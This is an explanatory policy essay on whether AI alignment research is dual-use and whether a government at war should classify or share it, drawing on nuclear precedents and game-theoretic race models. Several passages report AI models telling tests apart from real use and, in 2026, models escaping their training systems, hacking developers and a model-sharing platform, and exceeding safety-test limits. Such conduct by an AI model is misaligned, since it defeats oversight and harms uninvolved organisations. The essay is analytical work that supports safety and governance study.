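# Is AI Alignment Research Dual-Use, and Should Governments Classify It?

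## What alignment research is and what it would mean to classify it

Alignment research is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers or users intend and stay within limits those people set. It is a young branch of computer science. AI companies, universities and a few government institutes do most of it, and they publish much of what they find. Classification is a government's formal decision to keep information secret, with penalties for anyone who discloses it without permission. Governments have long classified weapons designs and intelligence. Whether they should also classify advances in alignment, especially during a war with another state that has advanced AI, depends largely on what those advances do. A method that stops a model from deceiving its user seems worth sharing with everyone, but it might also have military uses, since an army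 might want it for the same reason a hospital would.

The usual definitions of alignment cover both civilian and military uses. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these may be the intentions, values or norms of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The users could therefore include a military general staff.

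### How developers train a language model

Most current alignment research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Such a model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers have the network predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce five more questions in the same style, because web pages also contain lists of questions.

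Developers then train the base model further to behave as they want, in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good responses and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward automatically. No such checker exists for honesty, tact, or judging whether a question about poisons comes from a worried parent.

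Learning from human feedback fills that gap with people's judgements. In the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The same technique can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to follow instructions.

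Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Nobody writes a model's rules by hand, so even its developers cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Researchers search for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts or steps of reasoning, and sometimes alter those patterns to see how the output changes. Safety researchers hope to use these methods to catch a model that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons.

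An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or whether it lies when telling the truth would mean failing its task. A poor result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's ability, so careful testers work at elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools or additional training to get the model to show its full ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

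### Capability and usable capability

If a car can reach 200 kilometres an hour but starts on only two mornings out of three, its owner can't rely on it to get to work and takes the bus. A mechanic who repairs the starter makes the car reliable without raising its top speed.

An AI system's *capability* is what it can do under the best conditions, reliably or not. Its *usable capability* is what it does reliably when an operator asks for it. The base model that answers a question with more questions has a lot of capability but little usable capability. The two can differ widely even after post-training. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

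Much alignment work resembles the repair to the starter. A researcher can truthfully say that a method adds nothing to what a model can do at its best, even though it makes the model far more valuable to a buyer or an army. Armies have a particular reason to care about alignment. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says that misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives other than the intended ones, can arise in training without any adversary's involvement and may get worse as systems become more capable. If that is right, a defence ministry cannot count on a stronger model to solve the problem.

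### Three meanings of "dual-use"

People who call alignment research dual-use may be making any of three claims, and an argument for secrecy that holds for one may not hold for the others.

The oldest meaning of "dual-use" is that the same tool serves civilian and military ends. Nuclear technology is the standard example. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* notes that the physics that powers reactors can also serve weapons development. A method for keeping an AI agent on its assigned task through a long job would be dual-use in this sense if it worked as well for an army's supply planners as for a parcel company. An engineer can determine whether a technology is dual-use in this sense by examining the technology itself, regardless of who else is working on it.

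Among AI researchers, "dual-use" more often means that work advances both safety and capability. RLHF is the usual example. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite it as a safety technique with "capability externalities", or performance gains that accompany the gains in safety, also called capability spillovers. Establishing that a technique is dual-use in this sense requires measuring its effects on both safety and capability, not just inspecting it, and the answer may depend on the tests chosen or the strength of the model. It also matters how other people use the result. For example, a safety researcher might find a way to keep a model's behaviour steady on unfamiliar inputs, as one component of a larger plan for controlling very advanced systems. A company with no interest in that plan could use the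 component alone to sell its product in new markets.

In the remaining sense, alignment research is dual-use because its techniques steer a model toward whatever the person using them wants, good or bad. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define alignment narrowly, as a system trying to do what its designers or users want, and observe that such a system will work toward bad outcomes if those people have malicious goals. Their example is constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. Whoever writes the list could choose harmful ones, and the method's inventors at Anthropic acknowledged in 2022 that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from outside, carries the same risk. Many safety researchers want systems to have it,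 but an operator who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply this charge to only some safety work. Research that only makes a model's behaviour more stable, for instance against prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, does not change the direction of that behaviour, and they think it leads less directly to misuse. Their main concern is a future system that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work, and they call their conclusion about it speculative. For present systems, they suggest only that the same tradeoff might exist in a milder form.

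A method can have one of the three properties without the other two. For example, arms-control inspectors and civilian regulators could both use a method for proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model, so it has both military and civilian uses. But Bucknall and colleagues expect such a method to have little effect on how capable the most advanced systems become, and it does not steer a model's behavior.

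### The degrees of secrecy

Formal classification is at one end of a range of measures, several of which AI companies and the US government already use. The measures differ in who makes the decision and who has to obey it.

| Measure | Who decides | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The company | Its staff and contractors, and anyone who would steal the secret; a rival who makes the same discovery independently may use it |
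| Voluntary withholding | The researcher or laboratory | Only those who agree to it |
| Export control | A government agency, in the US chiefly the Commerce Department | Anyone who would send a controlled item or know-how abroad, or release it to a foreign national at home |
| Secrecy order | The US patent commissioner, at the request of a defence or security agency | The inventor who applied for the patent, and others who have notice of the order |
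| Formal classification | The president and officials who hold delegated authority | Chiefly officials and contractors with authorised access |

A company keeps a trade secret for commercial advantage, while researchers who voluntarily withhold a result do so because they believe publishing it would do harm. Withholding can be partial. For example, a laboratory might share a result only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through a government AI safety institute. Both kinds of secrecy last only as long as the people who hold the secret want to keep it, and a researcher at another institution can publish the same idea at any time.

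Export control has the force of law and targets foreign recipients, but in practice it can also cut off Americans. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

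That directive applied to finished models, while other controls apply to hardware. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any data centre, regardless of location, that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Neither measure applies to research papers. US export rules generally exclude information that is already public, which leaves much of the existing alignment literature outside them. Unpublished work is more exposed to these rules. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics who work with colleagues in rival countries may have to consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, which includes encryption software.

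A secrecy order stops an inventor from disclosing an invention and holds back the patent. It can cover a private inventor's work even if the government didn't fund it. But it depends on a patent application, which makes it a weak tool for alignment research in practice, because researchers who put a new training method online the week they finish it may never file one.

Formal classification ordinarily covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. The US government already classifies some of its own AI testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to assess models' cyber abilities. It is less clear whether classification can cover a method that a company invents on its own premises.

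Nuclear weapons are the main exception to that pattern. Under the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, without an official having to classify it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, finds that the act's restrictions may well apply to AI models that can supply nuclear information. This is one reason private companies do not test models for such knowledge on their own. Anthropic, for example, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, to assess its models. However, the act restricts nuclear information, which does not include techniques for making a model honest or obedient.

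All these measures let a government silence people within its reach, but none can stop an enemy's scientists from finding the same method themselves.

### The question and the three positions

Should a government, and especially a government at war, classify advances in alignment research?

One position is that governments should keep alignment methods secret, because whatever makes AI systems dependable would make an enemy's systems dependable too. The opposite position is that governments should share them even with the enemy, because a system that escapes its developers' control could endanger both sides. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment methods should be published because classifying them would leave adversaries using less safe ones. A middle position is that governments should decide field by field. Bucknall and colleagues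 do this for rivals in peacetime, and judge verification methods and shared safety protocols easier to cooperate on than evaluations or common infrastructure.

No great powers have yet fought a war in which this choice arose, so part of the evidence has to come from precedent. The disagreement turns on these points of fact:

- how much learning from human feedback, interpretability and evaluation each add to capability, and to usable capability in particular
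- whether anyone can measure a gain in safety apart from a gain in capability
- whether a more controllable AI system is a better weapon
- what happened when governments tried to keep cryptography, another largely defensive technique, to themselves
- what the law would let a government at war do to privately produced research
- whether safety research gets worse when fewer people can check it

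## The case for keeping alignment advances secret

Few people who argue for secrecy in AI single out alignment research. Most want to protect trained models or discoveries that make models more capable, and their proposals cover alignment methods only when those methods also make models more capable. The case for classifying alignment research in particular rests on four arguments with separate premises, so a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

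### A rival would use the capability gains

Even if a laboratory develops a method for keeping an AI agent on task only to make the agent safer, a rival that reads the paper can use the method to build an agent that finishes long jobs. The argument for secrecy assumes that many safety methods also improve capabilities in this way, that rivals would use them, and that rivals would not soon have found them on their own.

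Spillovers from alignment research are most plausible when the research makes AI capabilities more usable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment techniques essential for making AI behaviour predictable and useful, which are both qualities an army wants in its AI systems.

Publishing an alignment method also lets rivals develop it further. RLHF, for example, led to constitutional AI and to direct preference optimisation, a simpler and more efficient method that trains a model directly on people's preferences, without a second model to predict them. A government that releases an alignment method cannot know what improvements will follow or who will make them.

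Some advocates of secrecy would share nearly all ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues. They argue that building an aligned system is harder than building a merely powerful one, and that far more people and money are devoted to the easier task. They therefore expect a published idea to mostly help those building powerful systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, came close to keeping its alignment advances secret. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its director Nate Soares explained a decision to share less of its research by default. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered the institute's research overall, so this is a rare case of people withholding alignment work itself. Much of that work aimed at what the institute called "deconfusion", which meant replacing muddled ideas about advanced AI with ones clear enough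 to reason about. The policy still allowed some publication. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which described the policy, also listed several new alignment posts, and at least one researcher who joined later kept his own work public. By the end of 2020 the institute's leaders had concluded that the research they were withholding had largely failed, and they moved their main effort elsewhere. Outsiders never saw most of the results, so they cannot judge whether the policy kept anything valuable secret.

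The weakest premise in the case for secrecy is that a rival would not find the method independently. The more a safety technique improves a product, the more reason every developer has to look for it, so a rival is most likely to discover the techniques that improve products most. Secrecy might still delay the rival by some months, which could matter in a war. If a technique makes a system safer without otherwise improving it, keeping it secret only prevents the rival from making its own systems safer.

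### An obedient system obeys a malicious owner

An alignment method can also do harm by working as intended. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about future superhuman systems, their main concern.

The argument for secrecy begins with an AI system that is capable of seizing power and whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system would have a reason to seize them. That is the usual reason for wanting to align it. But if the designers succeed, the system pursues the goals of whoever it is aligned to, and those people hold more power than any technology has yet given anyone. They could use it to subdue everyone else. They could not do this with an unaligned system, because it would keep pursuing other goals instead of carrying out their plan. Alignment therefore makes a takeover by the system less likely, but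 makes a takeover by the people who control it more likely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the definition of alignment alone implies that aligned systems are easier to misuse. If developers aligned a system with the interests of every being whose welfare matters morally, there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be safe enough not to seize power without being obedient enough to serve a dictator. And a system might share the goals of the people who control it today without following them when they change their minds, which would make it poorly suited to a long and complicated plot.

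Whether alignment work makes misuse more likely is an empirical question. After examining actual techniques, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential ones, to the extent that they work, probably do raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The techniques are general, so a developer who has trained a model to refuse harmful requests can use the same procedure to train the refusals out, and so can a thief who has stolen the weights. What a person can do depends on access. Anyone with a chat window can try to trick a model into ignoring its training, but RLHF requires the ability to train the model further. Representation engineering, which changes behaviour by inserting patterns into a model's internal activity, requires access to those internals.

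They do not recommend secrecy, however. They say alignment may still be worth pursuing if it reduces the risk of a takeover more than it raises the risk of misuse, and they ask that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of who might abuse the method. Their tradeoff supports classification only if the malicious actor lacks the method and could not obtain it elsewhere. That is false for RLHF and constitutional AI, which their inventors published years ago, but it could be true of a future technique.

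In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a similar argument about censorship and manipulation through models that people already use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. They examine three stages in the making of a model and find actual cases of misuse at each.

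Developers filter the text they use to train models, for instance to remove adult websites. Chinese companies use similar filters to remove politically "problematic" material, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe. Researchers have found that Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily shaped the text available in that script.

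China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company can use the same post-training methods to make a model refuse these prompts as it uses to make the model refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

Once a model is in use, its provider can still steer it with hidden instructions or filter what it writes. Changes to the hidden instructions apparently moved Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, towards Musk's political views. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged it.

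These cases show that governments and companies do turn alignment methods against users. They are weaker evidence for classification, because most of the methods are crude. A government cannot now make a keyword list, a set of forbidden questions or a paragraph of instructions secret. The Grok case supports secrecy somewhat more. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led the model to praise Hitler, and a more precise alignment technique might have spared its owner that embarrassment. Better methods would help a competent propagandist. But Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose more, opening their alignment policies and training data at least to independent auditors. They also note that a government intent on censorship has other means, such as banning foreign models.

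### Publication is permanent

Advocates of secrecy argue that officials should wait to publish a method when they do not know whether it is dangerous. A government can later release a harmless method it classified by mistake, but it cannot recall a dangerous one after publishing it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this reasoning to AI by analogy with biological weapons, where anyone could exploit a published recipe indefinitely. They would protect model weights and "research ideas", which could include alignment methods, though they do not single these out. Their most specific proposal is an international ban on releasing the weights of models as skilled as expert virologists.

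Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly want to keep this information from terrorists, and from insiders who would leak it on principle. They consider keeping it from a rival superpower implausible. Closing every route for espionage could take years. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send their skills abroad. The strategy therefore supports secrecy against small groups, but it gives a government at war with a great power reason to doubt that it could keep its secrets.

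The LessWrong essay *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* adds that developers scrape published safety research into their training data, and that new models may learn from it how to recognise a test. The mechanism is speculative, but if it works, withdrawing a paper would not undo the effect on models already trained.

The best-known precedent for withholding research comes from nuclear physics. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how it began. By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and that the split released more neutrons, which made a bomb conceivable. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University, tried to persuade American, British and French colleagues to keep their results from Germany. He failed that year, partly because of trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot's group in France and partly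 because the Americans did not all agree. The US government's uranium committee had no interest in imposing controls. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit.

Probably the most important paper that physicists held back in 1940 reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Some reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and the measurement indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would be excellent. The Americans built their reactor programme around it. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and ruled graphite out. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it for key experiments.

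The physicists also planned for the secrecy to end. From June 1940, a committee under Gregory Breit reviewed papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually print these papers under their original dates, so that the physicists kept the credit for being first. AI researchers also compete to be first and could use the same arrangement.

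The graphite case shows that scientists with no legal powers can keep a useful result from a hostile state. However, the secrecy only took away one chance for the Germans to notice their own measurement error, and would have achieved nothing if they had measured correctly. Quist says only that the German programme "might have been significantly different". The physicists also had the cooperation of the major journals' editors, whereas an AI researcher can put a paper online without asking an editor. Germany's failure to build a reactor did the Americans no harm, but if an enemy fails to align a powerful AI system, the resulting accident may harm other countries too.

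Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that governments will lift secrecy once the danger has passed. The first draft of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Its drafters found the line between the two hard to draw, and the final act controlled nearly everything about atomic energy. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that scientists could share nuclear research with industry (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Alignment methods can go out of date within a year or two, so keeping them secret for eight years would be nearly as irreversible as publishing them.

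### A lead buys time for safety work

A developer nine months ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing a new system and still release it first. If sharing its methods cuts the lead to three months, the developer has to test less or fall behind. This argument for secrecy assumes that sharing alignment research shortens the lead, and that the leader would spend the extra time on safety.

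Mark and Scher come close to this argument in discussing a legal scheme for classifying AI research. They observe that governments may want to stay ahead in a strategic technology, keep "key intellectual property" from rivals and dangerous methods from malicious actors, and reduce the risk from misaligned superintelligent systems. Under the scheme, which is modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, Congress would let certain agencies classify research even by private scientists, who could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. Scher works at the institute that adopted nondisclosure in 2018, but both say they are not specifically endorsing the scheme as a priority, and most of their paper is about whether American courts would allow it.

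The scheme would cover discoveries that advance the creation of models, but it does not mention alignment research as a category. It might cover an improved form of RLHF, since developers use RLHF to make their products. It probably would not cover a method for detecting deception in a finished model, unless developers also used that method in training.

The same distinction limits the argument about leads. A developer has a lead when it can build stronger or more useful systems sooner than anyone else. Sharing a method that makes models more honest but no more useful reduces that lead only slightly. The lead shrinks more if the method makes models more useful, but only because of this capability spillover.

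The leader also might not use the time well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that strong competition between firms or states encourages reckless development, which is a reason to want a comfortable lead. But a government at war would face great pressure to use its extra months to work on weapons. A large lead may not last long either, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to leave them far behind.

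*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* objects that classification leaves adversaries with less safe methods, and that objection applies here too. The extra months might help Americans avoid an accident but would not help prevent one in an adversary's laboratory.

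## The case for sharing them, even with an enemy

An AI system that escapes its developers' control can reach any computer on the internet, so it may harm countries other than the one that built it. A government that keeps an alignment method from its enemy leaves its own people exposed to accidents in the enemy's laboratories. The argument for sharing is therefore based on self-interest and requires no goodwill towards the enemy.

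Small accidents of this kind have already happened. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several from the summer of 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI models escaped the computer system where they were being trained, then hacked OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety test. These were not catastrophes, but several victims had no part in building the models or running the tests.

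*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building very advanced AI is faster and easier for people who disregard safety. If so, the developer with the weakest safety methods may finish first, and a government's own caution gives it only limited protection.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models this with a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. If the leader slows its research to roughly the steady pace that minimises worldwide risk without giving up its lead, the chance of a catastrophe is still 57 per cent, and the follower's systems account for 33 of those 57 points. The totals are high because Gan starts from a pessimistic scenario, in which the leader's development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The follower's share is large partly because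 Gan assumes it learns slowly, and sharing safety research would help it learn faster.

Versions of this view have wide support. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature" (quoted in Bucknall and colleagues). In 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called AI safety a "global public good". In 2025, scientists from several countries drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that identifies work even competitors have reason to do together.

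Writers in 2026 have made this case in terms of national interest. Zhang and Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States "does not need to trust China" to gain from narrow cooperation on safety. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the columnist Thorbecke calls rogue AI "a cross-border conundrum" and asks for more published safety research. She also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, who wants international cooperation on self-improving AI to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world".

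All of them were writing about rivals at peace, and none proposes giving a method to an enemy during a war. The case for doing so has to extend their reasoning to conditions they did not discuss.

### When sharing pays

A government deciding whether to share a method can compare two quantities. Let *d* be the amount by which sharing cuts the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe both sides suffer. Let *L* be the government's own loss from that catastrophe, and *m* the cost to it of the military gain it hands over. Sharing pays when

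*d* × *L* > *m*

Suppose a method would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, so that *d* is 0.02. The government puts its loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units and its loss from the rival's military gain at 15. Sharing then reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than 15, so the government should share even if it gives no weight to the lives of the rival's citizens.

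War could reverse the answer by raising *m*, because an enemy already fighting can immediately use a more dependable system against the country that shared the method. If *m* rises from 15 to 40, the government should share the method only if it cuts the risk by more than four percentage points.

The rival's reaction could also reverse this conclusion. If the rival deploys its system sooner because it seems safer, part of the safety gain disappears. If the risk then falls by one point instead of two, the benefit of sharing is only 10, and a harm of 15 outweighs it even in peacetime.

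The chance that the rival will find the method anyway makes the decision less important, but it does not favour either side unless it affects the benefit and the cost differently. If that chance is one half, sharing makes a difference in only half the cases, so the benefit falls from 20 to 10 and the cost from 15 to 7.5. The benefit is still larger, so the government should still share.

Nobody knows how to measure *d* or *L* for a catastrophe that has never happened. A defence ministry that thinks AI systems cannot escape control will set *d* at zero and share nothing, while one that fears human extinction will share almost anything. The formula is clearest for methods with almost no military value, since any real reduction in risk then justifies sharing them. Bucknall and colleagues describe one possible example, a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve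 itself without human approval and that reveals no sensitive information.

### How a rival might respond to a safer system

Drivers wearing seatbelts may drive a little faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it usually offsets only part of a safety device's benefit. Competition among AI developers can make the effect worse, because a developer that accepts more risk may beat one that does not.

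Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how this works in a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Each developer chooses a combination of safety and performance, and at any given time more of one means less of the other. A safety breakthrough that everyone learns about makes every level of performance safer. Because developers are competing, they use some of the gain to raise performance instead of keeping it all as safety. In some cases they use all of it, and the systems they deploy are as dangerous as the old ones.

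The safety gain remains if developers are already pushing performance about as far as they can, because they can't trade the extra safety for more performance. The model therefore implies, oddly, that safety research may do the most good in the hands of people who care least about safety. A moderately careful rival has been holding performance back and can respond to a small breakthrough by holding it back less. Modeling Cooperation notes that a shared breakthrough can even raise the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

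Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study two states instead of competing companies. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology and some chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, or it can deploy any version that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the contest and to cause a disaster. A less powerful version is safer because the state understands it better. A state at the highest level can deploy without danger. A disaster costs each side 1, victory costs nothing, and defeat costs an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity.

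They then vary the danger of the most powerful version. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, the states can settle into deploying nothing while the gap lasts, and only the less powerful version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, each state always deploys the most powerful version it can. A shared safety method that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the contest as a whole more dangerous, even though each deployment would be safer. A much better method would avoid the problem, since the overall risk is also low when the technology is very safe.

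This result is harsher than Modeling Cooperation's, probably in part because the states choose among a few fixed versions. A small change in danger can make them switch to the next version, whereas a developer with finer choices would adjust a little.

Enmity changes this result. States that hate the thought of losing will deploy the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous. If they are already doing that, a safety method cannot make them more reckless, so the whole improvement lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a safety advance is more likely to reduce the overall danger when enmity is high. So although war raises *m* in the sharing formula, it also makes the rival less likely to squander *d*.

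The same scale helps in estimating *m*, the military harm from sharing. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 and enmity is 0.6, defeat counts as a loss of 600. An *m* of 15 then means that sharing raises the government's chance of defeat by 2.5 percentage points. With *d* at 0.02, sharing is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance by less than about 3.3 points. If enmity is 0.9, as in a more bitter war, the limit is about 2.2 points. The limit changes fairly little, so the decision depends mostly on how much the method would help the enemy win. The model assumes that both sides fear the catastrophe more than defeat, so it doesn't cover a government that considers them equally bad.

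Withholding a method can also make a rival more reckless. In the model, a hostile state that is somewhat behind, but still has a fair chance of winning, gambles on technology it poorly understands. It may become more cautious once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people also leaned more towards the unsafe option when they were losing. However, a state that is hopelessly behind may not compete at all, and helping it become a contender increases the danger.

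Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially. That advice relies on the simplifying assumptions that each state can see exactly how much the other knows and that research advances at a fixed rate regardless of spending. Where several patterns of behaviour are stable, they examine the least dangerous one, which real governments may fail to reach. They also assume that disasters happen only when a state deploys the technology, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face broke out during training. A method that prevents escapes during training might do some good before the rival decides whether to deploy.

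A different model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives more encouragement for sharing. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and both risk disaster whenever the best system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Faster safety research favours restraint, because a firm that pauses can safely continue sooner. But making it less dangerous to run ahead of the research favours racing. By that logic, a government would do better to share tools that speed up a rival's safety research than a patch that makes a system slightly less likely to fail once it has outrun that research. Both firms may still race, however, even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

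### Sharing in return for restraint

A government could trade its methods for concessions. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

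Paying the laggard to stay out would not work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain holds only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares useful technology, and they do not model safety research separately. A pure safety method might work poorly in such a bargain, since it would do little to help the laggard if it resumed the race.

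Gan considers safety research as one term of an agreement to pause AI development. If the follower matches the leader's safety research during a 36-month pause, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Because a safer pause is worth more to both countries, they have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspections. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. But in this model safety knowledge adds nothing to capability, which amounts to setting *m* at zero. If the follower could use the same knowledge to build stronger systems in secret, the leader would have less time to respond to cheating, and the gain would shrink.

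### Permissive action links

The United States once helped the Soviet Union, its main enemy, secure the nuclear weapons aimed at American cities. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. In 1962, the Kennedy administration ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. It also had reason to want them on Soviet weapons, because a single Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a nuclear war.

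In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium at the University of Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. A Soviet engineer could learn that a coded switch interrupted the arming circuit without learning anything new about how to build the warhead.

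Later locks were harder to share. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why the United States shared nuclear safety technology in some cases and withheld it in others. The government's willingness to help was enough for a simple device. Complex devices also required practical know-how, which engineers pass on by working together, and that contact risked exposing weapon designs. Such transfers depended on trust that the two countries' scientists had already built. American and Russian laboratories had that trust after the Cold War, but the United States did not give China comparable help with its locks in the 1990s.

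Alignment methods only partly fit this precedent. A competent laboratory can learn a method like RLHF from a published description, as it could with the early locks. But RLHF is part of how a developer makes a model useful, whereas the lock was separate from the warhead and did not increase its explosive power. A lock can even hamper its owner. Stafford and colleagues count fitting one as a trade-off between safety and military readiness, presumably because a missing code could delay an authorised launch. Sharing the locks therefore did little or no military harm to the country that shared them, and may even have helped it. Whether the same is true of a method that makes AI systems obey orders depends on how much an army gains from that control.

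The closest match to the early locks would be a simple shutdown mechanism that a developer could add to a finished system. Interpretability tools may be more like the later locks, since using them well can take practical experience and access to a model's internals. AI methods also go out of date quickly, so the two sides would have to keep meeting after the first briefing.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks to argue for keeping competitors safer, but warns against advancing Chinese capabilities in the process. It suggests the United States may do better to avoid technical matters and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

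The United States and the Soviet Union were also at peace, though only narrowly. McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis, but Soviet forces were not about to use coded switches in combat against American troops. The locks are therefore good evidence that a government will protect a dangerous rival from accidents when it gives up almost nothing by doing so, but weak evidence of what it would do in a war.

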